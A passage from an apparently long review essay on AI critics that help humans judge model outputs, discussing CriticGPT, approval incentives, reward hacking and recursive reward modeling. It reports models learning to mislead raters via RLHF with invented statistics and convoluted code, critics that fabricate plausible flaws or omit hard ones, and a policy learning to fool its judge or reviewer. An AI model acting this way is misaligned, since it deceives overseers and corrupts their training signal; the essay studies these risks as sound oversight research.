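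The verdicts on TheoremQA are more worrying. Its questions are hard and unfamiliar, the kind on which overseers most need critics. Xi and colleagues used their critic with a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 21.4% of the questions correctly. The critic's verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, whereas rejecting every answer would have been right 78.6% of the time. The critic must have failed to reject at least two in five of the wrong answers. The critic trained by CTRL's method was right 21.1% of the time, about what it would have scored by approving every answer.

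CTRL also judged pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and picked the better one 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that training a model to criticise code improved its performance on logic puzzles by 6.1 points, although solving puzzles is not the same as criticising solutions. All these tasks have known answers, so the results show transfer from one checkable task to another.

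Xi and colleagues also trained a critic for summarisation, where no exact check exists, using a reward model in place of the answer key. They used the same reward model to measure the improvement. Their method can therefore run without an answer key, provided developers trust the reward model.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training models to answer questions using an automatic check of correctness with training them using a reward model. With the automatic check, performance on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever prompts the researchers used. With a reward model, training on chat prompts improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on checked mathematics problems did. Critics may behave differently, but if they don't, a critic trained only on checkable tasks will be least useful on open-ended ones.

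A more direct test would be to train a critic on programs, give it research plans in which experts had planted mistakes, and count how many of the mistakes it found and how many flaws it reported that weren't there. None of these papers describes such an experiment.

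## What a critic learns from judges who make mistakes

For open-ended work such as a research plan, developers have no automatic check to replace human judges. They can train a critic on human approval, but the critic then learns from the judges' mistakes as well as their correct judgements. It is rewarded for every nonexistent flaw that judges accept and gets no reward for a real flaw that they reject.

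### What approval rewards

Suppose a critic earns one point for each comment the judge accepts and loses half a point for each comment the judge rejects. If the judge accepts a comment with probability a, its expected reward is

a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 1.5a − 0.5

This is positive whenever a is above one third. The comment's truth matters only if it affects a. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

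| Comment on a program | True? | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crashes on a stated input | yes | 95% | 0.925 |
| Two distant functions treat an empty value differently, which destroys a backup | yes | 25% | −0.125 |
| An unfamiliar library makes it insecure | no | 60% | 0.40 |
| A variable has a vague name | yes, but trivial | 50% | 0.25 |

To maximise its reward, the critic reports the crash, adds the false warning and the complaint about the name, and never mentions the backup. Training on approval can therefore teach a critic to invent convincing flaws, pad its critiques with nitpicks, or leave out flaws that are hard to explain.

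A harsher penalty fixes only some of this. If the critic loses two points for each rejected comment, a comment is worth making only when a is above two thirds. The critic then drops the false warning and the complaint about the name, but it has even less reason to mention the backup. That comment becomes worthwhile only if the critic explains the flaw better or the judge gets better at following explanations.

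CriticGPT's training did not explicitly reward or penalize individual comments, because contractors ranked whole critiques. But a comment that contractors believed would usually have raised a critique's rank, and one they disbelieved would have lowered it. Training makes high-scoring critiques more probable whatever the reason for the score, so a critic can learn to make convincing but false comments without intending to deceive.

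The problem is worst when the answer is correct. Suppose a critic makes 100 false claims about correct programs and a careful judge rejects 95 of them. Training then makes the five accepted claims more likely, so the critic learns to imitate only false claims even though the judge was right 95% of the time. When a program is flawed, such as one with a planted bug, the critic can also make valid claims, so the accepted ones may not all be false.

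### A false flaw that sounds right

The encryption program from the first section shows how hard a false flaw can be to recognise. A participant in an earlier study of secure programming wrote it. The program uses a method that produces an encrypted message together with an authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. CriticGPT made two specific comments:

- The program imports its library, pycryptodome, under the name Crypto instead of the "preferred" name Cryptodome. This risks a collision with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library.
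- The program discards the authentication tag, so nobody can verify that the message is intact.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of the flaws reported here is not real, without saying which, but the comment about the tag is correct. The program discards the tag when it encrypts a message and checks no tag when it decrypts one, so a recipient would not notice if someone had altered the message on the way.

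The comment about the library is more likely to be the problem. The library's developers publish it as two packages, one imported as Crypto and the other as Cryptodome, so importing Crypto is normal for the first package. That package can conflict with the old library if both are on the same computer, but the old library's last stable version does not offer this encryption method. The program would therefore stop with an error instead of encrypting the message insecurely.

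Both comments quote a real line, describe a consequence and use the right technical terms. The one about the library is partly true, because the old library exists, is outdated and shares the name. A rater who looked up those facts would confirm them all and might approve the comment more confidently. To reject it, they would have to ask whether those facts amount to a flaw in this program. Another rater might decide the warning is true but unimportant and call it a nitpick.

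Saunders and colleagues noticed that it is difficult to detect in an experiment when critiques have misled labellers. Labellers who saw critiques from a model found more faults in summaries and gave them lower ratings. That would happen if the critiques had exposed real flaws, but also if they had led labellers to abandon a correct view of good summaries. The critiques themselves can also look the same in both cases.

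Breaking the symmetry requires someone who knows whether the answer is flawed, as the writers of the misleading summaries did. For ordinary summaries, Saunders and colleagues had only labellers' opinions, and the critiques might have misled some of the labellers.

If a critic always objects, a judge can learn only from the content of its objections. The five language models in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, for instance, all produced some kind of critique when asked to review a claim. These were ordinary models given a prompt, and a model trained as a critic might learn to approve more often.

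### Nitpicks and the cost of a longer critique

CriticGPT made one clearly useful comment on another participant's encryption program, which was that the decrypting function returns raw bytes instead of an ordinary string. Anyone can confirm this by encrypting and decrypting the word "hello". CriticGPT also criticized the program for having no error handling for a message that isn't a string, although the question had asked for functions that handle a string.

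A nitpick like the second comment is safe for the critic. It is true, so a careful judge will not call it false, and the critic can make it without understanding the program well. Instructions to avoid nitpicks can lower its value, but CriticGPT's contractors also had to favour comprehensive critiques, so how many nitpicks the critic could include without penalty depended on how the contractors weighed the two instructions.

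Longer critiques, as explained earlier, catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and false flaws. A simple model shows why. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the main bug and a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. With k comments,

chance of naming the bug = 1 − 0.7ᵏ

chance of at least one false flaw = 1 − 0.85ᵏ

| Comments | Names the bug | Contains a false flaw |
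|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 51% | 28% |
| 4 | 76% | 48% |
| 6 | 88% | 62% |

Going from one comment to two raises the chance of naming the bug by 21 percentage points and the chance of a false flaw by 13. Going from four to six raises them by 12 and 14 points, so the trade-off is worse. Real critics probably do even worse towards the end of a long critique, because they have already made their best comments.

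The trade-off involves invented bugs as well as length. McAleese and colleagues observed that models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. A critic that flags possible bugs on weak evidence will report more of both. The search procedure described earlier lets developers adjust this balance after training.

After training, CriticGPT's critiques contained false flaws and nitpicks less often than ChatGPT's, but still far more often than critiques written by contractors. The researchers list the high absolute rate as a limitation. Some of the gap between CriticGPT and the contractors comes from the rating form, which asked whether a critique contained at least one false flaw. Contractors made fewer comments than the models, so they had fewer chances to be wrong.

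A more serious problem is that contractors decided which flaws were false. If CriticGPT invented a problem and they believed it, they did not count it as a false flaw. Training could therefore have lowered the measured rate by teaching the critic to invent fewer problems, or to invent ones that contractors don't recognise as false.

The benign explanation is probably the main one, since the critic before the search step also became more conservative, and a critic that produces less text has fewer opportunities to include fabricated claims. The published ratings are not enough to confirm this, but experts with plenty of time could test it by checking a sample of the claims that contractors had accepted from each model.

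Newer models face the same trade-off when they judge research. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77.0% of 100 research proposals with high soundness ratings. When the researchers replaced the datasets and measures in each proposal with ones from an unrelated field, it approved only 1.0%. But models were too lenient towards the subtler flaws that occurred naturally in weak proposals.

An aggressive prompt made the models reject sound proposals 63.8% of the time on average. Some of those rejections might have been right if the models had detected flaws that human reviewers missed. So the researchers repeated the calculation for work that had earned an oral or spotlight presentation, which should contain fewer such flaws. The rate fell only to 61.3%. Telling a model to be harsher evidently does not make it much better at identifying weak proposals.

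Training and better tools can help a critic catch more problems while raising fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines of a program, but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the whole repository and the ability to run code reduced the false alarms and helped it catch more critical issues. People who evaluated comments from a version trained for code review found fewer incorrect or unimportant ones.

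OpenAI chose to let this reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use to train models to write code, but they warn that a model trained to pass such checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. A false alarm that wastes two minutes of a programmer's time can do more lasting damage in a training signal.

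In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments without seeing who or what had written them, and here too the critiques from models were disproportionately weak. The experts usually spent five to fifteen minutes on even a short position and its critique. A judge with less time might give an elaborate but weak objection too much credit.

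### Flaws that the critic leaves out

An omitted flaw is harder for a judge to catch than a false one, because nothing in the critique points to it. Contractors could mark CriticGPT down for missing a serious problem only if they knew about the problem from a description or had noticed it themselves.

CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, probably because of how it was rewarded. If contractors seldom planted a type of error, a comment about it would seldom match the description of the planted bug in front of them, and they would have to check it without help. Leaving out such comments could improve CriticGPT's average rank even when many of them were true.

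A model may answer the wrong question because it has misunderstood the user. A contractor who inserts bugs into a finished program is more likely to add a wrong index or leave out a condition than to introduce this kind of misunderstanding. A critic trained on these edits could become very good at finding wrong indices while learning that remarks about the user's intentions are rarely rewarded. The search step, which forces the critic to write more, improved results on both sets of bugs, so it seems to recover some of what the critic would otherwise leave out.

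Some flaws may be hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues compare this to recognising a cat in a photograph, which most people can do at a glance, though they would struggle to explain why the animal isn't a dog. A model might likewise detect that a summary is poor without being able to write a critique that a person would accept. Saunders and colleagues say that this problem may be a core difficulty of alignment and that their approach does not address it.

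If a critic detects a flaw but can't explain it convincingly, more training on human approval will not necessarily help. When every explanation it tries fails to convince the judge, none is rewarded, and training has nothing to reinforce. To find out how common this is, researchers need to separate the flaws a critic misses from those it detects but doesn't explain convincingly.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

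Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the difference by giving one model three jobs. It wrote answers, acted as a discriminator that says whether an answer is flawed, and wrote critiques. They trained the same model on all of these tasks together, so that a difference in performance would not come from one model being more capable than another. They then compared the quality of the answers obtained in three ways:

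- **G (generator):** The model writes one answer.
- **D (discriminator):** The model writes two answers and keeps the one that its discriminator considers less likely to be flawed.
- **C (critique):** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person, or a program standing in for one, judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are, and the answer with the less severe valid critique wins.

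The critique-discriminator gap is D − C. If it is positive, selecting answers with the discriminator gives better answers than selecting them with critiques, which suggests that the model detects flaws its critiques don't convey. D − G and C − G measure how much each kind of selection improves on a single answer.

Consider a task on which each answer is simply right or wrong. If a proportion p of the answers are right, selection matters only when one answer of the pair is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Let s be the chance of choosing the right one from such a pair. The final accuracy is

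p² + 2p(1 − p)s

Suppose 60% of the answers are right. Choosing at random (s = 0.5) gives 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 60%, the same as G. A discriminator that chooses correctly 90% of the time raises this to 79.2%, and a perfect one to 84%.

Saunders and colleagues measured these gaps on summaries, judged by people, and on synthetic tasks, judged by a program that made no mistakes. D and C were both better than G except where a model could not do the task at all. The critique-discriminator gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the task of satisfying a list of logical clauses. It was negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, meaning that selecting by critique worked better than selecting by discriminator on those two tasks.

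The gap did not clearly close as the models grew. For summaries, it stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. It may have shrunk on most of the synthetic tasks, but it widened on reading comprehension. All of these models date from 2022, so the results are only weak evidence about the gap today.

The gap can be negative, even though a model should have to detect a flaw before it can explain it, because C includes help from the judge. Suppose the model must criticise two sums, one correct and one with a wrong digit. It identifies the wrong digit but also invents an error in the correct sum. The checking program confirms the real error and dismisses the invented one, so the right answer wins. The critic is not penalised for its false claim, whereas the discriminator had to decide without anyone checking its decision.

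With a fallible judge, the same critic can look much worse. Suppose the critic always finds the real error and always invents one for the correct sum, and the judge believes 40% of the inventions. If the judge considers both flaws equally severe in those cases and picks at random, the right answer wins in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the mixed pairs.

| How the answer is selected | Right choice in mixed pairs | Final accuracy | Gap (D − C) |
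|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 90% | 79.2% | – |
| Critiques, perfect judge | 100% | 84.0% | −4.8 points |
| Critiques, judge believes 40% of false flaws | 80% | 74.4% | +4.8 points |

The two cases use the same critic and discriminator but different judges, so the gap depends on the judge as well as on the critic's ability to put its knowledge into words. Results with a perfect checking program are a best case for critiques, because a developer who trains on human approval relies on judges who sometimes believe in flaws that aren't there.

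The formula also shows that trends in the gap can mislead. If the model improves until 95% of its answers are right, mixed pairs become much rarer, and the same ten-point difference in s between discriminator and critiques produces a gap of about one point instead of 4.8. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the gap can shrink simply because the model makes fewer mistakes, even if it explains the remaining ones no better than before.

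A positive gap on summaries has an innocent explanation too. The discriminator might base its prediction on the style of a labeller whose summaries are often criticised, without detecting any flaw in the summary itself. Saunders and colleagues raise this possibility and also point out that people supplied the ground truth for summaries, so the measure would be misleading if those people systematically overlooked certain flaws.

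Part of the gap may come from judging each answer by a single critique. When people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, they selected better answers. Showing only the most promising of the eight also helped, but less. Neither method seemed to do as well as the discriminator.

The researchers also used the critiques to select from more than two answers. Selecting from four worked better than selecting from two. The results were noisy, but selecting from eight may have worked worse than selecting from four. A decline would make sense because an answer with no valid critique against it wins, and a set of eight is more likely to include an answer with a serious flaw that the critic misses. Selection then favors answers whose flaws the critic misses, much as training favors critiques that wrongly convince the judge.

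McAleese and colleagues found another problem with the measure when they trained separate models, called discriminators, to recognise programs with planted bugs. They gave the discriminators extra examples of good and bad code to make them as accurate as possible. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

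Critics caught more of these bugs than we would expect if the discriminator's verdict showed everything the model could detect. Writing a critique may help a model find a flaw because it has to work through particular lines before reaching a conclusion, whereas a discriminator gives its verdict at once. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out what a model can detect, and they left the gap to future work.

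Their finding also means that the critic can leave many detected flaws unexplained even when the gap is small. Suppose that out of 100 flaws the discriminator detects 70 and the critic explains 60. If 45 flaws are on both lists, the discriminator detects 25 that the critic does not explain, and the critic explains 15 that the discriminator misses. The totals differ by only 10. To learn what the critic leaves out, researchers would need to compare the two lists. The 54% covers only cases chosen because the discriminator had failed, and McAleese and colleagues give no matching figure for cases where the critic failed.

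### Evidence that approval training misleads raters

The best-known test of whether training on approval makes a model more misleading used answers, not critiques. Wen and colleagues (see the first section) found that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. For programs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters did not seem to be making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

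Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggested that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on that evidence. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence in it for the original claims.

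We therefore cannot use the figures from Wen and colleagues to measure how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and those in the first section deserve less weight than they seemed to. But one corrected experiment does not show that the effect is absent. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and consider this clear in theory and already seen in practice.

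The same incentive applies to critiques, because the reward depends on human belief in both cases, though some tactics would carry over more easily than others. The model that Wen and colleagues trained supported wrong answers with invented statistics, and a critic could support a false claim of a flaw with an invented quotation from a library's manual. The trained model also argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. A critic could likewise learn to avoid contradictions that would expose a false critique.

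The trained programming model also wrote convoluted code, so raters resorted to simple tests, which the wrong programs passed. A critic would have less scope to mislead judges this way, because a critique is short, judges can reject one that makes no sense, and they can run the program to check a claim that it crashes on a certain input. A critic trained on approval would therefore probably learn to claim false flaws that no quick test can refute, such as security risks under rare conditions. The comment about the encryption library fits this pattern, but a single example cannot show that training produced it.

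The evidence for critics themselves is more indirect. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often contractors believed a false flaw before and after the critic's training, a comparison that would correspond to the central measurement in Wen and colleagues' study. As explained earlier, the preference results cannot distinguish a more accurate critic from a more persuasive one.

Evidence from the code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe is encouraging but has a similar weakness. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments are positive, but users can also approve of a convincing false alarm. A code change made in response to a comment is stronger evidence that the flaw was real. But programmers often make these changes with the help of Codex, the same underlying model that wrote the comment, so the change is not always independent confirmation.

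Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the related danger that the model which writes code will learn to get past its own reviewer. They say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they rely on proxies. Programmers revise the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The researchers take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective. The lower figure could also reflect differences in the code or in how its owners respond.

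Researchers could, without much difficulty, test directly whether training makes a critic's mistakes more persuasive. They could take programs that extensive tests have shown to be correct, collect the false flaws the critic reports in them before and after its training, and ask raters with limited time which ones they believe. If raters believed a larger share of the flaws reported after training, the critic's mistakes would have become more persuasive. The researchers would also have to count the false flaws, since a critic that seldom invents any could be worth having even if those few were very convincing.

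Developers who cannot run such a test can still look for mistakes in their own ratings. The main rater for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* reviewed the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest language models acting as raters. This can uncover careless judgements, but a persuasive model could also change the rater's mind for the worse. The dataset keeps every original rating, so anyone can later check whether the revised ratings are better.

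## Whether critics improve people's judgements of answers

Raters may prefer a critic's critiques to anyone else's and still judge answers no better with its help. The critiques might repeat what the raters would have noticed anyway, or convince them of flaws that aren't there. To find out whether a critic helps, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others, then compare how well the two groups judge answers.

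### Eight suggestions for each summary

Saunders and colleagues ran such an experiment with their 2022 critic, which was trained to imitate human critiques. They asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each question had three summaries: one from the model, one from a person doing their best, and one that the same person had made misleading on purpose. One labeller reviewed each summary without help, and another saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful they were. Labellers with critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it.

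Labellers who saw the model's suggestions found about 50% more flaws in little or no extra time. The additional flaws were mostly minor, but some were major or critical. Most of the flaws these labellers listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted. So they were mainly judging critiques instead of searching for flaws, which is how critics are supposed to change a rater's job. In an earlier trial, labellers listed more flaws per summary when they had more suggestions: 0.74 with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

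A longer list could just mean that labellers accepted bad suggestions, so the recorded flaws hidden in the misleading summaries are a better test. Labellers found these flaws 27% of the time without suggestions and 45% of the time with eight, so they still missed more than half. The standard error is about 5 points for each figure and about 7 for the 18-point gain. The improvement is probably real, but could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

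The writers judged about the same share of critiques valid with suggestions (71%) as without (73%), but the lists were longer with suggestions. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. That trade-off is good for someone who wants to fix the summary, but it would be worse on sound summaries, where there are few real flaws to find and invalid critiques could still mislead.

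Finding flaws is also only part of judging an answer. Raters in RLHF usually compare answers, and Saunders and colleagues tried that task before they turned to flaw-finding. They took the joint verdict of five unassisted people as the truth and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people helped significantly. Critiques written by the model gave small improvements, within the noise, although comparisons became faster. The researchers dropped this design because it needed much more labelling to show an effect.

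The result suggests that the problem was the model's critiques rather than the idea of showing critiques to raters. But the test was also biased against critics. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five unassisted people had missed, a rater who acted on it would have counted as wrong.

### Contractors working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues pre-filled contractors' critique forms with comments from CriticGPT. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but seldom added any. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques.

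On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT over critiques that people wrote alone in 60.4% of comparisons (95% interval about 56% to 65%). In separate comparisons, raters preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques over people's in 62.8%. The difference between these rates is well within the margin of error, but the results give no sign that raters liked the joint critiques better than CriticGPT's own.

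The contractors contributed by removing false claims. The joint critiques were far more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer false flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. The researchers could not get the number as low at the same level of comprehensiveness by adjusting CriticGPT's search. But the joint critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, perhaps because there was little left to find, or because contractors stopped looking once they had a plausible list.

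This experiment shows that people can improve a critic's output, which matters if developers want to use the critiques. It is weaker evidence that people understand the programs better, because a contractor could produce an excellent critique by keeping the critic's correct comments without understanding them.

### Answers once rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that raters had already missed. They had CriticGPT critique a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques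 and gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The difference between 24% and 6% does not show that critiques make reviewers four times as likely to notice a serious problem, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported something, whereas the 6% comes from a sample that the critic had not filtered. Suppose that a second contractor working without critiques would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic reports problems in 250 answers, including all 60, then reviewers will mark down 60 of the 250, or 24%, even if they learn nothing from the critiques. If the critic instead reports problems in nearly every answer, the two samples are almost the same and the critiques account for most of the difference. McAleese and colleagues do not say how often the critic reported a problem.

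The reviewers could also have believed the critic when it reported flaws that weren't there, a risk that the second contractors in the replication did not face. A cleaner test would use only answers in which the critic reports a problem and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers. Experts could then determine which of the lowered ratings were deserved.

Even on the least favourable reading, the critic was useful for choosing which answers to recheck, though that is different from helping a person judge the answer in front of them. Developers can't afford to have every answer checked twice, so a critic that flags which quarter of the answers to recheck would save them a lot of money.

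### Choosing the program that works

The least encouraging result comes from the experiment with competition problems mentioned earlier, the only one in either of OpenAI's papers that scored people's verdicts against an objective record of which answer was right. McAleese and colleagues chose problems so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to write a program that passed the tests. They paired a program that passed with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to say which had passed, without running the code.

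Some contractors saw one critique of each program, and others saw none. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for a critic to help. The contractors who saw critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers describe the findings as "broadly negative".

The researchers blame the critic's lack of computing power compared with the search for solutions. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts may well understand it too poorly to spot the bug in a failed attempt, at least in a single critique. They did not test whether more computing power would help the critic. It was also an early critic, without the search that lengthened CriticGPT's critiques.

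The conditions also made critiques hard to use. One program in each pair was correct, so any fatal bug a critique reported in it wasn't real, and the contractor had to work out which of the two critiques to believe. Running the program on a suggested input would often have settled this. In the other experiments, contractors could run code and typically spent about fifty minutes on a program. The result therefore doesn't show that critics can't help with hard programs. But it does undermine the assumption that a critic that finds planted bugs will also improve verdicts on problems near the limit of what the model can do, where people most need help.

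Later work gives some support to the idea that stronger critics would do better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps language models judge answers to competition programming problems and to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The critic raised the judges' F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings tested and gave no benefit in the other two. No people took part, so nobody yet knows whether contractors would gain as much from the same critiques.

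Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computing power a code reviewer needs. Using a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, their reviewer found a large share of the known serious issues in it. This is weaker evidence against the explanation for the competition result than it seems, because the test included only issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It therefore left out any bug that was too hard for the earlier reviewer. As computing power decreased, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

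### Relying on the assistant too much

If a critic is usually right, a busy rater may learn to accept whatever it reports. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the danger that raters who receive a persuasive explanation will always defer to the assistant. In that case, developers might as well use the assistant's verdict without the rater.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of help cause this. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's language model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. By itself, the assistant was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident.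 On those, its accuracy was 60.5%, while unaided raters in the main experiment reached 69.3%.

Different groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's output. Only the version with just the search results and the quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The table shows why the fuller version did not.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
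|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse than with no assistance |

The reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when they were correct and harmed them most when they were wrong. A version with two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed raters.

A critique resembles the harmful version because it asserts that something is wrong and argues for it. Developers could ask the critic to show only the relevant passage and its source, but this would often remove what makes a critique useful. Highlighting the faulty line in the file-opening program, for instance, would not tell a rater about the neighbouring directory. A test input might be a good compromise, since the rater can see what happens without having to trust the explanation.

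The benefit of assistance also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped significantly, and adding the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no assistance. It makes sense that a skilled rater gains little from an assistant that is right only 60% of the time. But the experiments on critics each measured the effect over a limited period, whereas developers would use a critic for months with raters who keep learning.

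Raters may not notice that an assistant is influencing them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the model was evaluated against these labels, its F1 score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were subjective, so the changed labels were not necessarily worse. But a developer could be badly misled in the same way if they measured a critic's accuracy with labels from people who had seen its critiques.

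A shared critique can also make raters agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers of a machine learning paper all saw the same AI critique. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so the closer agreement could easily be chance. If it is typical, agreement between assisted raters is even weaker evidence of their accuracy than the agreement rates discussed earlier, because they may all have picked up the same mistake from the critique.

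People can also rely too much on a critic when it finds no problems. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on OpenAI's deployed code reviewer "a serious risk", because teams might treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Teams would often see such reviews, since the reviewer comments on only 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change proposed within the company.

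Their only evidence about outcomes is that they have seen fewer cases in which code needed a bug fix after programmers had merged it into the main version. This number should not have fallen if the critic had only made programmers fix harmless things. But they give no figures and describe no comparison group, and the programmers' tools and the models that write the code could both have improved over the same period.

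### Models trained on assisted judgements

Developers want better judgements to train better models. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would compare two code-writing models, one trained on contractors' ratings made with a critic and the other on ratings made without one. They did not run this evaluation because of the cost. Instead, they assumed that ratings improve when contractors catch more bugs, and that better ratings produce a better model.

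They themselves give a reason to doubt this: a critic may remove some human biases and introduce others. Suppose contractors compare pairs of programs and, without a critic, choose the better one 70% of the time, with independent errors. With a critic, they choose correctly in 95% of ordinary pairs. But in one pair out of ten, the better program uses an unfamiliar library, the critic falsely warns against it, and contractors choose correctly only 30% of the time. Their overall accuracy still rises to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. However, a reward model trained on enough of the unaided ratings would learn the right preference in both kinds of pair, because the errors average out, while one trained on the assisted ratings would learn to penalise the library.

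The example is deliberately extreme, and unaided raters also have shared biases. But it shows why counting the bugs that contractors catch cannot replace a comparison between two groups of human raters who differ only in whether they have a critic. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, come fairly close to testing whether critics improve people's judgements. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks and trained it further on human preferences collected in three ways. Training on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. The average reached 72.1 when annotators also saw a language model's notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 with a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants.

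The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, but the sets were similar. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by at most 0.6 points, much less than the 2.8 points between the first method and the last. So help from tools and models can produce labels from which a reward model learns more. But the annotators got much more help than critiques alone. They also had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run code, and either could account for much of the gain. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues compared only reward models, not the models that developers would train with them.

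In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared the trained models but used no human raters. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique, written by the model being trained, arguing that the solution was wrong. Neither reward used the correct answers.

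Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without critiques and 74.7% with them. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap. The difference after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and would not know when to stop training. Without critiques, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With critiques, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

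This is the best evidence so far that a critic can improve the model trained under its supervision, but the result depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, which left less room for explanation. People may be harder to sway by length alone, but a developer using human raters would have to find the raters' weaknesses before the critic learned to exploit them.

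## Recursive reward modeling: critics for the critics

If people cannot tell a critic's valid claims from its false ones, developers can train a second critic to help. That would be a case of recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 for work that people cannot evaluate alone. Their examples include machine code, a company's computer network, and a gene introduced into an ecosystem, where its effects take a long time to appear.

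### The proposal of 2018

Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what users want "to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They say "easier" can mean less labour, less effort, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the sense of complexity theory.

Training then goes in steps:

1. People judge the outputs of an assistant, A₁, on a task they can evaluate alone. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use it to train A₁.
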